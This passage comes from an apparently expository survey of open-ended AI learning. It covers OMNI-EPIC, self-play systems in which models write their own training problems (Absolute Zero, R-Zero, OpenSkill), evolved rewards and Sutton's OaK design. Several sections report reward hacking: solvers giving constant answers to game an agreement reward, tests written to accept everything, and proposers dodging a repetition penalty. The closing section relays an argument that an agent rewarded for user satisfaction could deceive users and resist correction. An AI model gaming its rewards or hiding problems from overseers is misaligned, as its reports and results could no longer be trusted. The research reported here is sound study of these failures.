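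The indirect evidence is still fairly good. A random generator would almost never produce a search for a missing person in a two-storey building, a task with an obvious purpose. Such tasks are also a large improvement on the random programs that worried Jiang and colleagues, who wanted hand-picked seed tasks to provide grounding. Here, that grounding comes mostly from the model's training data.

That data is a biased record of human life, because people write more about what is unusual, dramatic or useful to strangers than about what they spend their days doing. OMNI-EPIC's football matches and moving bridges resemble video games more than ordinary errands, partly because one version of the prompt specifies tasks that are "fun or engaging to watch" and gives video games as a possible inspiration. A designer who wants ordinary chores can ask for them, much as the SIMA Team steered its task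 setter towards crafting. But the designer has to know what is missing, and can easily overlook a private habit that nobody writes about.

Filtering out repetitive tasks can also remove tasks that people care about. Gareth Wild's project was to park in every space of a supermarket car park, and each space is nearly the same task as the last, like collecting one more piece of wood. OMNI's filter would probably cut the weight of the second space to a thousandth, although the point was to park in all of them. Someone who practises the same piano piece every evening also wants to repeat a task.

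Repetitive tasks can still get past the filters. Many of OMNI-EPIC's 200 tasks involve fetching an object and bringing it back, with only the building or the time limit (three or five minutes) changed. Faldor and colleagues reply that such variations can make an agent more adaptable, which fits AdA's results in XLand. As further evidence that the system keeps producing new things, they count the tasks that an agent learned and a language model judged interesting. This count rose throughout their runs, but it depends on the same kind of judgement that the system used to select the tasks, so it would not reveal a blind spot that language models share.

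Zhang and colleagues expect the model's judgement of what is interesting to get worse if a system optimizes for it. OMNI only uses the model to filter tasks. A task generator trained to produce whatever the model rates as interesting might learn to write descriptions that sound exciting but don't lead to useful learning. They suggest collecting people's opinions of the tasks during training and using them to correct the model. This would also keep the model up to date as people's interests change, but the system would depend on people again.

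Faldor and colleagues also consider the objection that OMNI-EPIC may only be reproducing environments from its training data. They searched online for some of its environments and didn't find them, and they argue that copies would be useful anyway. This second reply is convincing for an agent meant to learn what people already do, since it needs faithful copies of common activities, but it doesn't help with activities that nobody has invented yet. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive of the system's own discoveries will lead the model away from what people have written, but 200 rounds in one physics simulator are too few to tell whether it will.

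## Absolute Zero and other language models that write their own training problems

In OMNI-EPIC, an already trained language model writes tasks and reward code for a simulated robot. A language model can also write tasks for its own training. Researchers mostly try this with programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

### Training with a verifier

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the usual set-up, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes, each problem comes with a verifier V, a program that decides whether an answer is right. The model writes several answers a₁, a₂ and so on to the same problem, and each earns

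rᵢ = V(aᵢ)

which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes answers like the correct ones more likely.

Many methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, every answer matches the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time.

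### Where developers get problems in 2026

For an arithmetic problem, the verifier only has to compare two numbers. Training an agent to handle invoices also requires an environment, such as a copy of an accounting program with a check on whether the agent paid the right invoice.

Companies that used to sell labelled text and pictures now build these environments. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that demand has moved from labels to tasks, environments and verifiers. A record of a complete piece of office work can sell for about 10,000 yuan, or roughly $1,500. Mercor, an American company that pays lawyers, doctors and other experts to evaluate models' answers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large AI models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relaying a report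 by The Information). In July, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

Developers' spending on environments alone is harder to determine. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, but that figure covers many kinds of data.

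The quality of supplier data varies widely. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a five-million-yuan order that passed through several subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan, and only 5% of the resulting data was carefully made. Buyers now test whether each supplier's data improves a model and drop suppliers whose data doesn't.

Developers can also generate environments. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), a language model starts from an existing task and rewrites its instructions, files, reference solution and tests together. The new environment enters the training pool only if the reference solution passes the tests. This excludes impossible tasks, but could still admit an environment whose tests accept any solution. *Agent-World* (2026) looks for an agent's weaknesses during training and generates more environments and tasks to address them.

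### How Absolute Zero works

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on problems it wrote itself. The procedure resembles PowerPlay, which searches for new tasks among all computer programs, but in *Absolute Zero* a trained language model proposes the programs, so most of them make sense.

Each problem has a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. For example, this program sorts the letters of a word:

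```
def f(word):
    return "".join(sorted(word))
```

The input "tea" gives the output "aet". One round of training goes like this:

1. **Propose.** The model sees a few of its earlier problems and writes a different program with an input.
2. **Check.** A Python interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects the program if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the problem.
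3. **Solve.** The system hides one of the three parts, and the same model tries to work it out.
4. **Train.** The model receives rewards for its proposals and its solutions, and training updates it on both.

Hiding different parts gives three types of problem:

- **Deduction** hides the output. The model reads the program and has to predict "aet".
- **Abduction** hides the input. The interpreter runs the program on the model's answer, so "eat" and "ate" are as good as "tea".
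- **Induction** hides the program. The model sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs. The program it writes must also work on the other half, so it can't just list the examples.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. "Zero" in the title refers to the problems used in this stage of training. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code, and its proposals included familiar exercises, such as computing the area of a triangle from its three sides.

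### What the proposer earns

The model attempts each new problem several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 |

A proposal that fails the interpreter's checks earns −1.

The proposer's reward is highest for the hardest problems the model can occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. The proposer receives 0.875 for a problem the model solves once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one it solves four times.

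Like other filters for medium difficulty, the proposer's reward can favour problems from which the solver learns nothing. For example, a program could do an enormous calculation and output only whether the result is odd or even. The program would pass the interpreter's checks, but a solver that can only guess would be right about half the time, so the proposer would earn about 0.5.

### Results against human-written problems

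Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others that started from versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and trained on problems that people had collected. The scores are average percentages on three coding tests and six maths tests:

| Training method | Starting model | Human-collected problems | Coding | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
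| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| PRIME-Zero | Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The best Absolute Zero model had the highest overall score, 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero, but the two started from different models. When both started from the same model, Open-Reasoner-Zero was 1.8 points ahead. Training on human-collected problems also did slightly better when both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B, scoring 20.5 overall to Absolute Zero's 19.2. Self-written problems can therefore compete with human-collected ones at this scale, but they aren't consistently better.

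The maths results are more surprising, because Absolute Zero trained only on problems about code. It raised the Coder model's maths score by 15.2 points, whereas models trained on human-collected coding problems gained 0.65 points on average. Larger models improved more overall, by 13.2 points at 14 billion parameters compared with 5.7 at 3 billion.

Training the proposer improved results only slightly. When Zhao and colleagues trained the Base model only on solving, its overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they also trained it to propose problems. When they instead stopped showing the proposer its earlier problems, the score was 43.8. Seeing them probably helped it propose more varied problems.

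### When both roles profit from a bad check

In this loop, the interpreter both rejects unusable problems and supplies correct answers. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated these roles in a similar system where the solver predicts a program's output. In some runs, the solver earned reward for matching the interpreter's output. In others, it answered each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the share of the 16 that agreed with it, whether or not it was correct.

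With the interpreter's filter on, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to 0.71 when the reward used the interpreter's answers, and to 0.67 when it used agreement alone. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 0.01 in every run. The training problems filled up with programs whose output can change between runs, for example because Python may list a set's items in a different order, so the solver had no single right answer to learn.

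The agreement reward failed in another way. The solver learned to give the same answer every time, which earns the full reward of 1 even if the answer is wrong. In one of these runs, the proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's true accuracy, so it also approached its maximum as accuracy fell to zero, and the model ended up worse at the task than before training. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

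Small failures in the filter are hard to notice. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between agreement and true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. When they let through 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.004.

The strict filter prevented collapse, but learning slowed after about 160 training steps and stopped at about step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the training pool. Although there are infinitely many Python programs, the proposer could no longer find many that were useful to the solver.

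Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time. Adding them only at the start may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues began with problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, coding scores rose sooner but levelled off at about the same height. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trained models to search for information using questions they wrote themselves, also found that most of the gains came within about 50 steps.

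### Answers by majority vote

R-Zero, a 2025 system, writes maths problems in ordinary language. A code interpreter can't check the answers, so R-Zero samples several answers to each problem and treats the most common one as correct. The proposer, the model that writes the problems, gets the highest reward when half of the answers match the most common one.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average score on seven maths tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6. They found two causes of the decline.

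One was a growing number of invalid questions, which lack a necessary condition or contradict themselves. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged 76.5% of the questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse, since only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid. The filter keeps questions on which the answers partly agree, and a question with no right answer can easily look moderately difficult. In a separate test, the researchers repaired 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273. A model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, while one trained on the original set scored 46.5.

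The other cause was repetition. The five most common question types grew from 17% of the training problems to 69% in five rounds. R-Zero penalizes similar wording, but the proposer could avoid the penalty by rewriting the same problem with different notation or phrasing.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to reject invalid questions, using labels from GPT-5.6 Sol. The proposer loses reward if more than half of the solver's responses reject a question. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others, and the proposer gets no reward if any of them is the same type. A question whose type makes up a share p of all questions passes with probability about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% for p = 0.1 and 6% for p = 0.3. Comparing each question with 16 others reduced repetition further but lowered maths scores, perhaps because it excluded harder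 versions of familiar problems.

R-Quest avoided R-Zero's collapse and reached its highest score, 51.9, in the tenth round, but this was only 0.3 points above its best score in the first five rounds. Removing the validity checks made it collapse late in training, while removing the repetition checks caused a milder decline.

Other systems that rely on agreement have similar trouble. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) compared majority answers with human-verified answers. In a basic version of the system, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 83% to 65% in five rounds. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), two models had to agree on the answers to questions about images. Another model judged 68.5% of the training questions accurate in the first round and 43.6% in the eighth.

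### OpenSkill writes its own tests

In *OPENSKILL*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that has to write both the instructions for a task and the tests for them. The agent reads documentation, code and web pages about the task, then writes up to four "skill" files of instructions, while the model's weights stay fixed. A separate session of the model writes tests, and the agent revises the files until its work passes, for up to three rounds. Each test is supposed to rest on something the agent can look up, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. The agent can't see the real tests until the end.

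On SkillsBench, a set of tasks from 11 fields, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 43.6% of the time with these skill files and 25.5% without them. The next-best automatic method reached 34.7%, and skill files written by people reached 44.5%. GPT-5.2 improved from 25.0% to 42.1%.

The agent's tests were a rather poor guide to the real ones, however. These are the results for 84 attempts:

| | Passed the real tests | Failed the real tests |
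|---|---|---|
| Passed the agent's tests | 33 | 25 |
| Failed the agent's tests | 8 | 18 |

The agent's tests and the human-written tests agreed 60.7% of the time. Predicting failure every time would have been right 51% of the time. Of the 58 attempts that passed the agent's tests, 43% failed the human-written ones. On a sample of 15 tasks, a language model judged that the agent's tests covered 120 of the 135 things the human-written tests checked. The agent's tests therefore probably covered the right things but often didn't check them well enough.

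More revision eventually lowered scores. On SocialMaze, a test of social reasoning, Opus 4.6 scored 82.7% with up to three rounds of revision, 79.9% with up to five and 78.0% with up to ten. The last two scores were below the 81.6% it got with no skill files.

People still choose the tasks in OpenSkill, and the agent only creates practice for them. (A later section covers agents without an assigned task, such as those that Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left alone on a simulated island.)

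### Tests that are too easy to pass

A model rewarded whenever its code passes its own tests can write tests that accept everything. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) calls this "permissiveness collapse". Suppose two of four candidate programs are correct. A reward based on the pass rate gives 1 to a test that only checks whether a program returns something, because all four pass, but only 0.5 to a test that accepts just the correct programs.

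The paper's remedy rewards a test for how much its result reveals about which programs are correct, as determined by trusted answers. The lenient test gets 0 bits and the accurate test gets 1 bit. A test that accepted only the two wrong programs would also carry 1 bit of information, so the method also requires correct programs to be more likely to pass than wrong ones. The method works only for problems with trusted answers, which a model's newly invented problems usually lack.

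Another remedy is to hide the code from whoever writes the tests. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a finding that tests written after the code catch 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently, because the later tests copy the code's mistakes. The self-play system that *Code-A1* (2026) uses for comparison hides the code for this reason. But then the tests can't target a particular program's weak points.

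Zhao and colleagues saw milder forms of the problem in Absolute Zero. When they asked the model to build harder programs out of earlier ones, it often wrote a program that just returned the earlier program's output. This satisfied the instruction without making the problem harder. Some programs also contained variables that revealed the answer. The researchers tried removing these variables, but performance on the self-written problems fell, so they left them in. This drop is weak evidence that the variables were useful, because problems are harder when they no longer contain the answer.

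Human-written tests need review too. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, after finding substantial faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked. Those 138 problems may not be typical of the whole set. Having a second language model review the answers is a limited safeguard, since *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* also cites evidence that wrong answers that fool one model often fool models from other developers.

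### Useless problems with a reliable verifier

A proposer can exploit its reward even when the verifier makes no mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Training started with 3,323 problems. For each problem the solver hadn't yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but simpler one. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver succeeded and on a score from a third model, the Guide.

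Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with less than 10% of the original problems. Many were solvable and difficult enough to earn reward, but they didn't help much with the original theorems.

The Guide is a frozen copy of the starting model that scores problems against a written rubric. It favours problems that relate to the unsolved theorem, have a simple conclusion and make no unnecessary assumptions. The researchers developed the rubric by reading generated problems during a long trial run and adding instructions about the faults they found.

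Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Their estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on the data, so the Guide's benefit is probably real but small. Connecting the new problems to unsolved theorems seems more important. When the researchers removed both this connection and the Guide, the system did no better than one trained only on the original problems. The full system's estimated limit was 7 points higher.

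*CompassPlay* (2026) gives the proposer a target in a different way. It uses Absolute Zero's coding problems but rewards the proposer for those that change the solver in a similar direction to training on 32 human-selected maths problems. Both systems use problems chosen by people to guide the proposer towards useful ones, much as Jiang and colleagues suggested with their seed tasks.

### Which human activities can a verifier settle?

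Absolute Zero could keep writing new programs forever, and Python can express any computation, but the interpreter can only check what a program returns. The solver could predict the output of a program about train timetables without anyone using the timetable to catch a train. If the model had learned the false claim that tomatoes cure flu, it could write a program that prints the claim, and the interpreter would confirm only the printed output. Absolute Zero also rejects programs with random outputs, which excludes ordinary dice games, although Zhao and colleagues hope to add such programs later.

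A model can improve at skills its training problems don't cover, as Absolute Zero's maths scores show. R-Quest's maths training also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coding score by 3.9 points. But maths and coding are closely related, so we can't tell from these results whether practice with code would make a model better at comforting a friend.

OpenSkill covers more kinds of work because its tests can check files and facts from the web. Its tests missed some qualities, such as whether a system of categories made sense as a whole. *J-Zero* (2026) goes further by replacing the exact verifier with a judge that trains alongside the solver. An independent evaluator agreed with more than 60% of one kind of training label, so many of those labels could be wrong. Pu and colleagues' experiments suggest that errors can build up when the system keeps learning from its own output.

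Bailey and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a perfect verifier may not be necessary because people often learn from problems they set themselves, even though they can't check their answers perfectly. They note, however, that Lean makes the proposer's job unusually easy because every statement already comes with a way to check a proof. For a physical task, the proposer would also have to supply the environment and the reward function.

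Buying training environments can widen the range of tasks, because experts can write criteria for legal or medical work that a code interpreter can't supply. But Huxiu reports that OpenAI and Anthropic choose what data to produce by its economic value. A purchased collection is therefore more likely to include a task about processing an invoice than one about making friends with a neighbour, even if someone found a way to check both.

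## Evolved rewards and OaK: one lasting reward, with subproblems made during life

The approaches so far all try to give an agent more goals and reward functions. Another view is that an agent needs only one reward function for its whole life, as long as it can set itself subproblems along the way. Someone who wants to cook for friends may have to learn to chop onions first, but nobody has to write a separate reward function for chopping. On this view, designers don't need a space of ultimate goals, but they still have to find the one reward.

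### The best reward isn't always the goal

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out that reinforcement learning works the same way wherever the rewards come from. In animals, they come from evolution. Evolution favours animals that reproduce, but the animals act on hunger, thirst and curiosity rather than on a reward for each surviving descendant.

Singh and colleagues therefore separate two functions that designers often treat as one. A fitness function F scores a whole life from the outside, and a reward function r guides the learner during that life. If h(A, r, e) is the history of learner A living in environment e with reward function r, the optimal reward function is

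r* = the r that maximizes E[ F( h(A, r, e) ) ]

where E is the average over the environments that the learner might be born into. The answer depends on A, so a slow learner may need a different reward function from a fast one.

In one experiment, a simulated creature lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners differ from life to life. Eating makes the creature full for one step, which adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the creature can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

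The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Full | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The fitness function doesn't depend on thirst, so a reward function identical to it would have the same number in both columns. With unlimited practice, the creature could learn to drink from those rewards too, because drinking leads to meals. But its life is short, and a creature that still moves mostly at random will rarely see a drink lead to a meal. If the food and water are in opposite corners, the trip takes at least ten moves, and the chance of going ten moves without becoming thirsty is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. With the reward function in the table, drinking immediately raises a hungry creature's reward from −0.05 to −0.01.

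The size of this difference matters. Fitness peaked when being thirsty as well as hungry cost an extra 0.04. Some reward functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the creature drank too much and ate too little. (The table also prefers being full and thirsty to being full and not thirsty, but the creature is so rarely full that this probably makes little difference.)

In another experiment, the food was inside two boxes, and the creature had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best reward function still gave a small reward for opening a box, so the creature played with the boxes during that time and was ready when food appeared. This reward came from a search for high fitness, though an observer might call the resulting behavior curiosity.

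These experiments show that the best reward for a learner can differ from what its designer wants it to achieve. They are less helpful for finding a reward that would lead to the whole range of human activity. The researchers let the reward depend only on hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes. With 20 yes-or-no conditions instead of two, a reward function of the same form would need about a million numbers. Someone also has to write the fitness function and choose the environments.

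### Rewards that change from one generation to the next

Richard Bailey (2025) used no written fitness function in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*. His simulated creatures, called Ents, eat plants, mate and live for at most about 200 seconds. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven components, including eating, reproducing, pain and collecting coins. The weight for pain is fixed, but the others can change.

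Each Ent inherits its weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward it will have earned from each component by a given age. Suppose a mother expected 3 points from coins by her age and has earned 4. Her offspring inherit a slightly higher weight for coins and a higher expectation. If she has earned only 2, they inherit a lower weight and a lower expectation. By itself, this rule would reinforce whatever mothers happen to do. It becomes useful because Ents that live badly have fewer offspring, so fewer of their adjustments are passed on.

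The main test was a useless hobby. Coins do nothing for an Ent, but the starting weights rewarded collecting them. When coins were plentiful, Ents spent so much time on them that they neglected food and mating, and the population died out. Bailey gradually increased the supply past this point, at a slower and a faster rate, and counted the populations that survived:

| What could change | Slower increase | Faster increase |
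|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Ents with fixed rewards could learn, but their populations died out before they learned to collect fewer coins. That policy would have earned more in the long run, because an Ent lost a point for dying early. When the rewards could change, the average weight for coins in the surviving populations fell from 0.3 to 0.04 or less. Genetic change was harmful under the faster increase, perhaps because some of the random variation weakened Ents that were already under stress.

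The coins' weight rose to the maximum of 1 when Bailey made them nourishing and fell to about 0.01 when he made them mildly poisonous. Of 12 populations, 9 survived the mild poison, but a stronger poison killed all 12. Ents that had never seen coins and started with a weight close to zero also learned to collect nourishing coins and ignore useless ones.

Bailey's method adjusts the weights of components he had already written, and he notes that it can't yet add new ones. Survival is also a questionable guide to what people would want an agent to do. The Ents nearly stopped collecting coins, an activity rather like Gareth Wild's parking project. People evolved too and still have hobbies, so selection doesn't always eliminate hobbies, but Bailey's experiments don't show what would preserve them.

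### One feature's path through OaK

Richard Sutton takes the single reward as given and focuses on the subproblems. His proposed design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". He wants it to contain "nothing specific to the world", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). In the lecture, he showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy, trying things like making a sound happen again. He argued that an agent should likewise invent its own subproblems, because designers can't build in all the possible ones.

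Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of an earlier talk, lists five steps: construct a feature, pose a subproblem about it, learn an option that solves the subproblem, learn a model of the option, and plan with the model. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sutton, Machado and colleagues had already tried the last four steps in a small simulated building.

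The building has two rooms with a doorway between them. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in a field between the start and the doorway gives a reward of -1, so the best route goes around the field.

A feature is a number that describes some aspect of the agent's situation. The one to follow here is 1 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. The subproblem is to make this feature high without ignoring the ordinary reward. If the agent stops after K steps in state s, its score is

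R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1)R_K + γ^(K−1)[ v(s) + (w̄ − w)x(s) ]

The R terms are the ordinary rewards along the way, and v(s) is the return the agent currently expects from state s onwards. The feature's value is x(s), and w is the amount the feature currently adds to v. The number w̄ is one of the highest values w has had, so the last term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is high.

In the experiment, w̄ was 1, and v and w were still 0 when the agent learned the option, so stopping in the doorway was worth 1. The safe route takes 12 steps and scores 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. A direct route of eight steps, three of them through the field, would score about 0.93 − 2.91 = −1.98, so the agent takes the safe route. If the subproblem were only to find the shortest path, the agent would cross the field.

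A very large bonus has the same effect. If w̄ is 100, the safe route scores about 89.5 and the direct route about 90.3. The agent in the experiment also took the shortest path when the bonus was that large.

The solution to the subproblem is an option, which is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. Here, the option takes the agent around the field and stops in the doorway, or takes it to the goal if it starts close to the goal. The option's model predicts, for each starting square, how much reward the agent will collect on the way and where it will end up. The agent learned both the option and its model while wandering at random, without having to carry out the option from start to finish.

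The agent can now plan with "go to the doorway" as if it were a single action. It found a good plan much sooner with this option than with single steps alone. The shortest-path option made planning slower than with single steps alone, probably because a good plan rarely uses it.

In a larger building with four rooms and unreliable movement, planning with options that respected the reward was again fastest. Planning with single steps eventually caught up and finished slightly ahead, although Sutton and colleagues think the difference may not be significant.

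A subproblem like this is useful only if the feature's contribution to value changes. If the goal moved from room to room, the doorway would be worth reaching only some of the time, and the agent would already know how to get there when it was. Unlike an agent that chooses goals by learning progress, this agent could keep an option for the doorway long after it had stopped getting better at reaching it.

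### The missing parts of OaK

The full design would then build new features from old ones, such as "in the doorway while carrying a key", and send them through the same steps. Sutton and colleagues didn't test this. They gave the agent one feature for each of the 72 squares and picked the doorway themselves. They also ran the steps one after another, whereas an OaK agent would run all of them at once for its whole life. In their plan, the features that prove useful for planning would influence which features the agent builds next.

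Constructing features is the most important step for an open-ended agent because it determines which subproblems the agent can pose. An agent that has no feature for "the other person looks worried" can't set itself the subproblem of changing how worried that person looks. An agent that could keep building new kinds of features would come close to producing new goal spaces, which Sigaud and colleagues' second-order open-endedness requires.

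Continual learning is also unsolved. When a neural network keeps training on new experience, it can forget old skills or gradually lose its ability to learn. In the May 2026 lecture, Sutton said of reliable continual learning, "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK. He mentioned possible solutions such as continual backprop, a training method that regularly resets little-used parts of a network.

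### The big world hypothesis

Sutton argues that agents should learn throughout life because the world is far more complex than any agent in it. Other people alone are too much for an agent to model fully, because their minds are as complicated as its own. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that, as a result, an agent may not have room for the best fixed solution, so it should keep revising an approximate one.

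For example, suppose an agent can store only one number, its forecast of the chance that a bakery will be open on a Sunday. In the north of a city 90% of bakeries are open, and in the south 10%. If the agent spends half its time in each, its best fixed forecast is 50%, which has an average squared error of 0.25. If it revises the forecast whenever it moves between them, the error falls to about 0.09. A bigger agent could store both numbers, but it would still run out of room in a world with enough cities.

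Lewandowski and colleagues make the argument precise by treating the agent as a program that runs inside its environment. They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can carry out any computation. An agent made of these cells is always smaller than the grid, however large the agent grows.

They also propose an objective called interactivity, which needs no outside reward. An agent scores well if its behaviour keeps getting more complex but remains predictable from its past. In practice, they measure how much better the agent predicts its experience than a copy that has stopped learning does. In their tests, ordinary deep networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear networks did better and improved as they grew.

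They prove that an agent that stops learning falls short on this objective, but the objective itself measures continued learning, so the proof doesn't show that such an agent would be bad at cooking or driving. The bakery example is a better argument for learning during life, although retraining a model every month may be enough where the world changes slowly.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

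In July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, an AI company, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's "holy grail" as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

The lab's first research post is about a much smaller problem, learning from a data stream that mixes useful signals with noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* explains that standard training spreads the blame for each error across the whole network, so the network also learns from the noise. Oak Lab's method, NetworkIDBD, gives credit only to signals that help with prediction. In tests, it found the real pattern when standard training didn't. This is relevant to OaK, which is supposed to learn a separate learning rate for every weight in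 its network, but the tests don't show whether an agent can make useful subproblems.

In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. This is a prediction about parts that OaK still lacks.

Ineffable Intelligence is a London company founded by David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and co-wrote *Reward is Enough*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, and that by September it had hired six senior people, four of them from Google DeepMind. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, say it is building a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without pre-training.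 These statements describe the company's aims and resources but don't give a reward function for such an agent.

### Can one reward lead to everything people do?

The main objection to this approach is that everything the agent learns depends on one reward. If that reward is for clean floors, an OaK agent might set itself subproblems about doors, buckets and stains, and could even learn some chemistry. But it would have no lasting reason to learn a song unless singing led to cleaner floors. Nobody has written a reward function that would lead an agent to music, friendship and parking in every space of a car park. Bailey similarly objects that broad rewards, such as one for each surviving offspring, come too rarely to learn from easily, and that someone still has to choose them.

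One reply, from *Reward is Enough*, is that maximizing a simple reward in a rich enough world requires almost every skill. But these skills, like the pebble collector's, would serve only the original reward, whereas people often play the piano for its own sake.

Another reply is to reward learning itself, for example through interactivity. Such an agent wouldn't run out of reasons to try new things, but it would have no reason to prefer human activities to other complex, predictable behaviour. Bailey also warns that novelty-seeking agents may abandon useful behaviour for something newer.

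In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton offer a more practical answer. They suggest basing rewards on measurements of the world, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would combine measurements like heart rate, sleep and steps walked into a reward. The system would then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user said they were. In effect, the lasting reward is the user's satisfaction, and the measurements provide more frequent rewards that can change with the user's goals.

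This would cover far more human activities than a reward for clean floors, because users would keep bringing new goals. But it would also bring back something like a goal space, limited by what the system can measure. It would work better for learning Spanish, which an independent examiner can test, than for becoming friends with a neighbour.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves the central technical problem unsolved. If the agent is ultimately rewarded for satisfying users, it can earn reward by deceiving or pressuring them into saying they are satisfied. Users can correct the reward when they notice a problem, but a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to hide the problem or prevent the correction. Byrnes thinks that people mostly avoid treating one another this way because evolution gave them social instincts that make them care about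 others, and that nobody knows how to write a reward function that does the same for an AI.

His objection is strongest for goals like friendship, where the user's report may be the only measure. It is weaker for a Spanish exam with an independent examiner, though even there the agent might find it easier to help the user cheat.

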